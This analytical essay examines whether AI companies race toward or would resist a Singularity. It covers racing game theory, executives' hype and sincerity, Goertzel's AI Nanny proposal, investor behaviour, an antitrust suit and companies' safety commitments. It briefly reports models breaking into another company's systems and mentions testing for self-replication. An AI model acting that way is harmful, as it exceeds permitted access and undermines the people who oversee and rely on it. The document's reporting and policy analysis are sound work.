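*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point with game theory. It is mainly about states, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. The table shows what a player gains, in arbitrary units, according to people who favour racing and according to the paper.

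| The player | The rival | Gain, according to supporters of racing | Gain, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, a player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the numbers because they think that a race makes catastrophes more likely and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. With these changes, a player gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their numbers it still never does worse than holding back. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that a player who holds back makes the rival less likely to race.

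Let q be the chance that the rival races if the player does, and p the chance that the rival races if the player holds back. On average, racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p, so holding back is better if p is less than two-thirds of q. For example, if a rival is 90 percent likely to race against someone who races, holding back has to cut that to below 60 percent. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of the payoffs matters in the paper, but a player would need considerable influence over the rival.

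The founders of a new laboratory may have had that much influence in 2015, when there were only a few serious ones. A laboratory that stopped today would have much less influence, because the others would still fear each other. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought countries weren't yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and staff still moved between laboratories and countries. Companies clearly are racing. A new entrant can even slow the leaders for a while by taking chips and staff they wanted, although higher prices eventually lead to more chips.

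The objection is much stronger when applied to one company than to all of them together. If five laboratories are within a few months of one another, removing any one of them would change little, and each can truthfully say so. Removing all five would probably delay a Singularity by years, because hardly anybody else could spend what they and their backers spend. Companies can therefore be bringing the Singularity about together even though each makes little difference alone.

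### Guessing intentions from resources

People sometimes infer a company's intentions from what it owns. *I know when the Singularity will occur*, a LessWrong post from the 2010s, did this with Google. It claimed that Google had already won the race to the Singularity because it had the most computing power, the best collection of people able to work on AI, and the largest stores of data and scanned books. According to the post, a competitor given a billion dollars that day would be 15 years and $299 billion behind. The post predicted that the first self-improving AI would run between midnight and 5 a.m. in California, when Google's servers were least busy.

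The writer later admitted to not really believing all of this, and thought only that Google was more likely to win than any other single contender. The writer also conceded in a footnote that Google might not be trying to win the Singularity, since an attempt to dominate search should look about the same. If so, Google's data centres are not evidence of what it wanted, because a company that cared only about search advertising would have built them too.

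One reader objected that Microsoft and IBM had each once looked like the winner. The reply was that those companies had never acted as if their goal was to develop AI. A company's conduct is a better test of its intentions than its resources are, and the reply describes IBM fairly well. However, another reader pointed out that IBM had built Watson, the most impressive AI that reader knew of. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued the opposite of the post, that big companies will resist a Singularity.

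Google's resources turned out to be a poor guide to results as well, since the much poorer OpenAI beat it to a popular chatbot.

### The explanation that it is all promotion

Executives' statements may be advertising, though they should be better evidence of endorsement than what their companies own. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets such warnings as claims that the insiders' work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology.

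Rivals make the same accusation. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, citing its ability to break into computer systems, Altman accused the company of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, sums up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he traces it back to 2019, when OpenAI announced its GPT-2 model and at first withheld the full version as too dangerous. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped write the announcement.

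Belsunces Gonçalves develops the suspicion into a theory. He sorts statements by AGI's promoters into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money), and five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. In his view, promoters give both near and distant dates because a near date makes investment urgent and a distant one excuses the lack of results. He notes that Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI, and so sells a remedy for a danger that his other company creates. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that AGI is a fiction that its promoters present as fact. His paper is theoretical, though, and doesn't test whether any of these statements raised money.

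In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) listed 19 people who direct the funding and development of AI, and chose 14 texts that seven of them had published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled the sentences that showed excessive trust in technology and those that resisted such trust, counted them per 1,000 words, and gave the more central kinds double weight. In a 2,000-word text, for example, six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that overrate efficiency (weight 1) add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points for trust. A text's score is its points for trust minus its points for resistance.

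Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen admitted risks, but all managed or justified them in a way that favoured technology. The remaining text, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, admitted none. Five of the seven writers became more favourable to technology over time. Pérez-Urbina also found that the leaders differ widely, and he doesn't treat his scores as measures of belief.

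Someone who admits a risk and then returns to technology may be using a sales technique, or may sincerely think that better engineering can make AI safe. Barkett found a similar pattern, "qualified acknowledgment", in Altman's and Amodei's essays. It also appears in the study's most cautious outlier, Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety rules, so it can't be used to tell salesmen from worried people. The study has no evidence on chip suppliers, because Huang is on the list of 19 but wrote none of the 14 texts.

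### Critics who think the beliefs are real

Other critics think the executives believe in the Singularity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their talk of it is mere promotion. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, examines public statements by futurists and executives and press reports on their projects. He uses "Singularity" roughly as Kurzweil does, to mean a merger of human minds with machines, and finds a desire to escape death behind it. His examples include Calico, which the head of Google's venture fund started in 2013 to "solve" death. Davis concludes that the desire is real but also serves corporate power, because AI makes people depend on a few companies that might one day escape the control of any state.

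Davis compares predictions of the Singularity to those of Harold Camping, an American preacher who expected the world to end in May 2011 and then moved the date to October. The comparison now fits poorly, because Kurzweil and Legg have kept their dates and many other researchers have moved theirs earlier.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broader claim that a group of ideologies drives the race to AGI, although not everyone in the race holds them. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that mostly concern enhanced humans, superhuman minds or the distant future. Gebru and Torres studied the writings of the race's leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and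 the history of eugenics. They argue that the seven movements share roots in eugenics, some of their members, discriminatory attitudes, and an expectation of either paradise or doom. They also argue that talk of AI safety lets companies avoid answering for harm they already do. They want developers to build systems for well-defined purposes, because nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

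Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that arguments in Silicon Valley often start from shared assumptions, for instance that the future will soon become very strange, but denies that the seven movements form one ideology. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet Gebru and Torres put both in the same bundle. This makes it hard to infer support for the Singularity from membership of these movements, since a person could hold all the shared assumptions and work either to bring a Singularity about or to stop it.

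### Sincere and profitable

Warnings can harm the companies that give them, which is some reason to think they are sincere. A company that has said its product might kill people will find it hard to persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, and it has given politicians a reason to regulate it. If it only wanted attention, it could seek it with less risk by promising to cure diseases.

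Holding back a product also costs money, though it is hard to say how much. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcaster Robert Wiblin's view that Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The post objects that Wiblin gave no basis for the figure, and that the model may not have been ready while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The figure looks high, since even in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Without knowing whether Mythos was ready, outsiders can't learn much about Anthropic's sincerity from the delay.

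People who leave the companies are better witnesses. Jacob Coxon worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, then quit in 2026 and said humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the forecast but thinks Coxon's account helps show what people at both companies believe. His view of the account carries some weight because he is a critic who accuses Anthropic of hype.

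Many of the beliefs are also older than the money. Belsunces Gonçalves lists Legg's 2011 forecast among the shifting predictions that keep investors interested, but DeepMind had no product to sell then and the forecast hasn't shifted. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies like OpenAI first used "AGI" as shorthand for a machine intelligence that would surpass people, and only later made it central to their marketing. The executives evidently didn't invent these ideas to raise money. Money may still explain why the ideas spread so far, because investors may have preferred to fund sincere people with this vision over equally sincere people with a less exciting one.

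The results of 2026 have confirmed much of what critics once called hype. In August 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as "not technically feasible", and a year later OpenAI's models were solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Jones wrote in October 2026 that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. Jones is right about the full version, which nobody has yet achieved, but overlooks the partial steps at Google and Anthropic. Success in mathematics does not show that AI will kill anyone, however. Jones mentions Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years or so at 10 percent. No result so far comes close to testing that figure.

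An executive can profit from a claim and still believe it. Suppose that nine out of ten executives who expect superintelligence predict it publicly, and that nine out of ten who don't expect it also predict it because doing so raises money. A listener then learns nothing from a prediction about whether the executive believes it. The profit doesn't make the prediction evidence of disbelief either. A surgeon who recommends an operation earns money from it, and usually also thinks that the patient needs it. Brockman's emails and notes from 2017 show both conviction and a wish to get rich.

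Even if all the talk were promotion, the companies could still be bringing the Singularity about, because they can buy the same chips with investors' money whether or not the executives who raised it were sincere. Belsunces Gonçalves himself holds that such fictions help bring about technologies that don't yet exist. An executive who promoted AGI without believing in it might therefore help cause a Singularity without endorsing or expecting one.

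## The argument that companies will resist the Singularity

Ben Goertzel thinks that large companies will eventually try to stop the Singularity, however much they did to bring it nearer. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, and he made the argument in a short blog post, *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (Goertzel, 2012). Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A public company acts to maximise shareholder value.
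2. A Singularity would make money and shares uncertain or meaningless.
3. A company sticks to its goal more rigidly than the people in it would.
4. So once large companies see a Singularity coming, they will try to prevent it.

Goertzel expected most people to go along with a Singularity as it approached, because their goals are vague and they readily change them. A company, however, has the precise goal of increasing shareholder value, and he wrote that neither abolishing scarcity nor abolishing the shareholders by uploading them into computers would serve that goal.

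Ordinary investment in AI doesn't count against Goertzel's argument. When one reader objected that Intel would hardly refuse to build its next processor, Goertzel agreed that companies would embrace new technology as long as it seemed likely to make them money. He expected them to change course only when further progress looked likely to make money obsolete and they had an alternative that would preserve it. This makes the argument hard to refute, since he can answer any example of heavy spending by saying that the moment hasn't come. It is also hard to confirm. IBM backed away from AI around 1960, but its managers were worried about frightening customers rather than about money becoming obsolete.

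### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's alternative was an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than people, that would stop anyone from building something much more intelligent. The LessWrong entry *Nanny AI* lists the components he suggested, including a global surveillance network, final control of all robots, a reluctance to increase its own intelligence, and a date on which it hands control to another AI.

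Six months before the blog post, Goertzel had wondered in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) whether some form of Nanny might be humanity's best path to a Singularity that reflected human values. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* distinguishes a Nanny that prevents a Singularity forever from one that delays it until people understand how to bring it about well. Companies that wanted to protect their shares would prefer the permanent kind, so they would have good reason to leave out the handover date.

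Building the AI Nanny would itself require AGI, though. A group of companies that planned to prevent a Singularity this way would spend years doing the same things as companies pursuing one, and only the last step would differ. This makes Goertzel's prediction hard to test early.

### Whose goals a company follows

The premise that companies maximise shareholder value fits IBM or Microsoft better than it fits some of the laboratories. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the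 directors. On most other matters, the seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share that carries no right to profits.

Anthropic may legally put humanity ahead of its shareholders, but it is unclear how much this changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has told its shareholders that it needs a process that could make their shares meaningless.

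Miller's *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) nearly reverses Goertzel's argument. Miller thinks public companies will tend to neglect outcomes in which money loses its value. He thinks private companies are more likely to consider them, because a controlling shareholder manages 83.2 percent of private companies, and an owner who runs the business cares about staying alive as well as the share price. On this view, a company that cared only about its shareholders' money would ignore a Singularity rather than resist it. Anthropic, Meta and Google have founders with enough votes to behave more like Miller's private owners. That could make these companies more careful, but a founder who wanted a Singularity could also pursue one at the shareholders' expense.

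Goertzel's argument also assumes that companies have goals of their own. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that companies are already artificial intelligent agents whose interests differ from those of individual people, though he thought the risks of a Singularity were very small. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts the comparison only in a limited sense. It says companies come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

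One of Goertzel's readers thought a company was just a group of people commanded by its dominant shareholders, who would try to own the Singularity rather than prevent it. The laboratories' record so far is closer to this view. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave and got the decision reversed within days. This suggests that a company's goals depend a good deal on the people in it.

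### What investors expect to happen to money

If investors expected money to lose its meaning, interest rates should reflect it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the theory that long-term real rates would rise if people expected either complete abundance or extinction, because they would have less reason to save.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously. That seems fair, but theory predicts that yields would rise if investors expected the end of money.

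The conventional explanation for falling yields is that investors became less optimistic about growth, but *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post about the puzzle, suggests that this may be incomplete. Yields could also fall because investors expected upheaval and wanted something safe to hold while it lasted. Such investors are worried about their incomes in a world where money still matters.

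The prospect of a Singularity might even raise the price of AI shares. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy these shares as insurance against a Singularity that takes away their incomes and reduces what they can consume. (Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface.) Investors can't buy a stake in privately held AI, so they pay extra for the AI shares that they can buy. If Chen's model is right, a company that cared only about its share price would have no reason to fear talk of a Singularity. But this insurance pays out only if shares and money still work afterwards, which they might not in Goertzel's Singularity, where income is pointless.

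Companies have given investors plenty of warning. OpenAI used to tell its investors that it was hard to know what role money would have after AGI, and advised them to think of their investment almost as a donation, but they still put in billions of dollars. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing and admits that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk warnings at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length means little, since the warnings from the quantum computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400 words.

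Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. They may have done so without dismissing the warnings that money could become worthless. If money bought nothing, cash and bonds would be as useless as Anthropic's shares, so holding them instead would not protect investors. Whether investors don't believe money will become worthless or see no point in planning for it, they give companies little financial reason to resist a Singularity.

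### Restraint when rivals carry on

Even a company that wanted to prevent a Singularity would have to ask whether holding back would make any difference. Suppose its shares will be worth $100 if it pushes ahead and $80 if it holds back, unless a Singularity makes them worthless. Suppose also that pushing ahead brings a 30 percent chance of a Singularity. The expected value of the shares if it pushes ahead is then 0.7 × $100, or $70. If nobody else could cause a Singularity, the company should hold back and keep its $80.

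But if there is a 25 percent chance that rivals will cause one anyway, holding back is worth only 0.75 × $80, or $60, and the company should push ahead. The two choices are worth the same when that chance is 12.5 percent. In this example, holding back is the better choice only if it cuts the danger by more than half.

Several of Goertzel's readers made the same objection without giving figures. Goertzel answered that large companies would act together by forming a conglomerate that used an AI Nanny and "mostly-benevolent force" to slow everyone down. This solves the problem of rivals only if the companies can form the conglomerate. Start-ups that exist to automate AI research have no older business to protect, Chinese laboratories would have to join or submit, and American law forbids many kinds of agreement among competitors.

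### Stross's alternative

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross imagined companies that would have no reason to resist. In his novel *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the hero of an early chapter sets out to "set the companies free". In Goertzel's description of the outcome, companies become superintelligent, modify themselves, leave Earth for computers in space and deal with one another through sophisticated auctions. Marszalski (2021) reads Stross as asking who may take part in an economy, since until now the participants have been people and the organisations they manage.

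*Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a similar outcome that doesn't involve spaceships. In its scenario, a programmer gives a successful investment program control of a fund, so that no person decides where the money goes. If software also takes over management and labour, the result is robot companies with robot workers and owners, and people no longer matter to most of the economy.

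Goertzel thought Stross's future was not wholly implausible, but he expected money to matter less as technology ended material scarcity. A reader replied that people would soon want to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, which would make resources scarce again. The reader has a point, since even a superintelligence would have to share out a limited supply of energy and computing power, and some kind of price would be a natural way to do that.

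Companies are nowhere near running themselves, but they are automating some of the jobs that this would require. Anthropic warned investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that it could lose track of parts of its own operations. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, still requires every company director to be a human being, but a director can approve whatever an AI recommends.

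Automation would strengthen one of Goertzel's premises and weaken another. As machines take over more of a company's decisions, its staff lose the ability to change its course. But a company that no longer depends on people is more likely to survive a Singularity, so it has less reason to prevent one.

### Anthropic's share price

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. Jeong (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that they closed at $106.45, up 15.86 percent, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

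If investors feared that a Singularity would destroy their wealth, they might well pay more for a company that slowed down. But that day Reuters also reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thinks this news and the rumours around it did most to raise the share price. Jeong also mentions bargain hunters, because the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent, and Alphabet, which had announced no delay, rose 7.4 percent.

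Anthropic's shares had also gained 10.98 percent on the previous Friday, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so the larger rise after it could have had unrelated causes. Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain leaves more than 14 percentage points, and nobody can reliably divide those among the delay, the encryption story and the bargain hunting. Andrews and Farboodi compared 30 releases. A similar test of delays would need many delays, at several companies.

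If the delay did cause the rise, investors may just have thought that keeping customers' trust, or making the model harder to steal, was worth a six-week wait, and neither reason has much to do with the end of money.

### Doubt as a way to avoid regulation

Besides resisting the Singularity, companies can resist regulation by encouraging doubt that superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Seth Baum examined this tactic in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), a paper from his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He calls scepticism politicised when people voice it for purposes other than understanding the subject. Tobacco companies are the classic case. They only had to make the safety of smoking seem like an open question, not prove that smoking was safe.

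Baum thought most doubt about superintelligence in 2018 was honest. He worried about what would happen once large companies had big profits to protect from regulators. He expected politicised doubt to work well, because the subject is uncertain and has many sincere sceptics to quote.

If anything, this kind of resistance would make a Singularity more likely. A government worried enough to act is one of the few things that could stop one, and the doubt would help keep governments from worrying.

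Baum's prediction has held up only partly. The heads of most of the large laboratories now say publicly that superintelligence is near and dangerous, which attracts investors as well as regulators. Opposition to limits comes more from suppliers. Parekh writes that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if laboratories slowed down, but that doesn't make Huang insincere. Private documents would be better evidence of what companies believe. The tobacco companies' files eventually showed that their researchers believed what their spokesmen denied.

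### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four paying chatbot subscribers accuse the laboratories of resisting progress by forming something like a cartel. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their case rests largely on the events of September 12, when Amodei published his essay urging companies to slow down together and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say the rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

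The plaintiffs don't mind companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law generally protects such requests. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among these companies control its safety. He seems to object less to limits on AI than to companies setting them privately.

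The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Competitors may do the same thing if each decides independently, and three executives who endorse a fourth one's essay could be acting independently or together. The companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court held that competitors can't justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A shared safety standard is easier to defend than a ban on price competition, but a promise only to slow down is closer to the engineers' ban.

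None of the four companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day. Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant steps that each company could take alone, but if he meant joint steps, he was accepting a legal risk that Amodei wanted to remove.

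At the time of the Associated Press report, no court had ruled on the claims or let the four subscribers represent anyone else, so the agreement was only an allegation. Proving it would do little to support Goertzel's theory, because the laboratories have an ordinary motive to form a cartel even if money keeps its value. Each spends enormous sums partly because the others do, and all of them would save money if they slowed down together.

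### Telling self-interest from caution

A company might ask for a slowdown today either to protect its shares or because it fears a catastrophe. Its motive would become clear if there were strong evidence that the next step was safe but would make its shares worthless, a situation no company has yet faced. A company that feared a catastrophe would then go ahead, while one protecting its shares would find a new reason to wait.

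Smaller signs of whether a company is cautious or self-interested may appear sooner. A cautious company should be willing to slow down alone even when it loses money by doing so, to accept the limits it wants for others, and to let outsiders judge when it is safe to continue. A self-interested company would prefer a rule that kept newcomers from training large models but let it keep using its own best models in private.

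By these standards Anthropic's delay is mixed evidence. The company acted alone, although Mowshowitz had concluded from its filing a month earlier that it wouldn't. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, but that leaves Anthropic to judge its own work. Its waiting period before using new models in AI research is also shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the difference with pressure from investors. Because the shares went up, the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if caution made its shareholders poorer. Extending the delay after the shares fell would be much better evidence of caution.

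## What companies have promised about safety and what they have done

Outsiders rarely learn whether a company would be cautious at its shareholders' expense, but they can compare its promises with its actions. The large AI companies have made public commitments about safety since 2018, and enough time has passed to check several of them.

### What makes a promise informative

A promise is informative if it is specific, outsiders can check it, the company must give something up to keep it, and breaking it has consequences. "We will develop AI responsibly" meets none of these conditions. A promise to describe a new model's abilities is specific and easy to check, but a company gives up almost nothing to keep it, because companies do that anyway to sell the model.

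A company's financial incentive to keep a promise depends on both the chance of getting caught breaking it and the size of the penalty. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company $100 million, and that breaking it would cost $150 million in fines and lost customers if anyone found out. If outsiders would notice half the time, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $75 million, and a company that cared only about money would break it. If they would notice nine times out of ten, the expected cost is $135 million, and the same company would keep it.

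In 2015 Elon Musk promised to fill any gap in OpenAI's funding. The promise was specific, easy to check and expensive, but nobody could enforce it, and he gave far less than he had promised. Promises without penalties are therefore a poor guide to what a company will do. But when a company keeps such a promise at a significant loss, that is better evidence of its motives than obeying a law would be.

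### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangers by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
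- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on society's greatest challenges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. The promise about weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own documents up to the end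 of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored every pair, and all four settled the disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Meta and Amazon had 20 each, Nvidia had 15, and Apple came last with 4, or 13 percent. The average across all 16 companies was about 53 percent. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

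The table shows where four of the companies won their points.

| Promise | Points available | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
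| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

IBM's points add up to 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16 out of 30, or 53.3 percent, which is almost exactly average. It got four of these points by default, for marking audio and images, because its main models produce neither. Without those four indicators, it has 12 of 26 points, or 46 percent. If every promise counted equally, regardless of its number of indicators, IBM would score 44 percent. The differences between the top and bottom of the list are too big to depend on such choices, but IBM's place in the middle partly depends on them.

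### Why a zero may mean silence

Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon met one, and the other eleven companies met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48. (The published paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, which doesn't fit with eleven zeros and a top score of two out of three.)

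IBM was one of the eleven. Wang and colleagues noted that it sells relevant security services but found no clear statement that it uses them to protect its Granite models. It would be odd for a company to sell such protection and not use it, so IBM's zero probably reflects a failure to disclose. The promise also matters less for IBM than for OpenAI, because it covers unreleased weights and IBM gives most of its models away. A thief would usually just get them earlier.

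Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score zero on them. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. But at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could presumably have disclosed something without much danger.

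A company could also score zero after doing part of what it had promised. IBM recruited staff volunteers and hired an outside firm to attack its models, but it got no points for red-teaming because it didn't show that the volunteers had covered the promised risks or explain how the outside firm worked. It lost its only point on public reporting because its published safety results left out chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

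The scores involve considerable judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76 percent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But about half of the answers were yes, so random answers would have matched about half the time, and the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the difficulty came from vague promises. For example, companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, but nobody had said what would count. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

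A point in the study's scoring doesn't prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but its models broke into another company's systems in 2026. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the promises already suited their business.

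The indicator most relevant to the Singularity is one of the three on red-teaming. To meet it, a company must test for every danger on the White House's list, including a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Meta and Microsoft missed it partly because they showed no tests for self-replication. None of the 30 indicators concerns AI that does AI research, which the White House and the companies evidently left out of the 2023 promises.

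The promises were also narrow in scope. Those made in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. By September, when IBM signed, the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The July wording wouldn't have covered IBM's small models.

### Seoul and the picture since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which safeguards its models need at each level of capability and which risks it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

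The Seoul promise is much more specific than those of 2023, and keeping it could be very expensive. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, ten of which had signed in Seoul. IBM isn't one of the twelve, although it had promised a framework. It may have thought that its models were too weak to need one.

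More recent assessments show that companies are publishing more about safety, but give little evidence of what the documents achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR saw evidence that isn't available to the public. It questioned whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold, which an outside reviewer can do only with evidence beyond the published framework.

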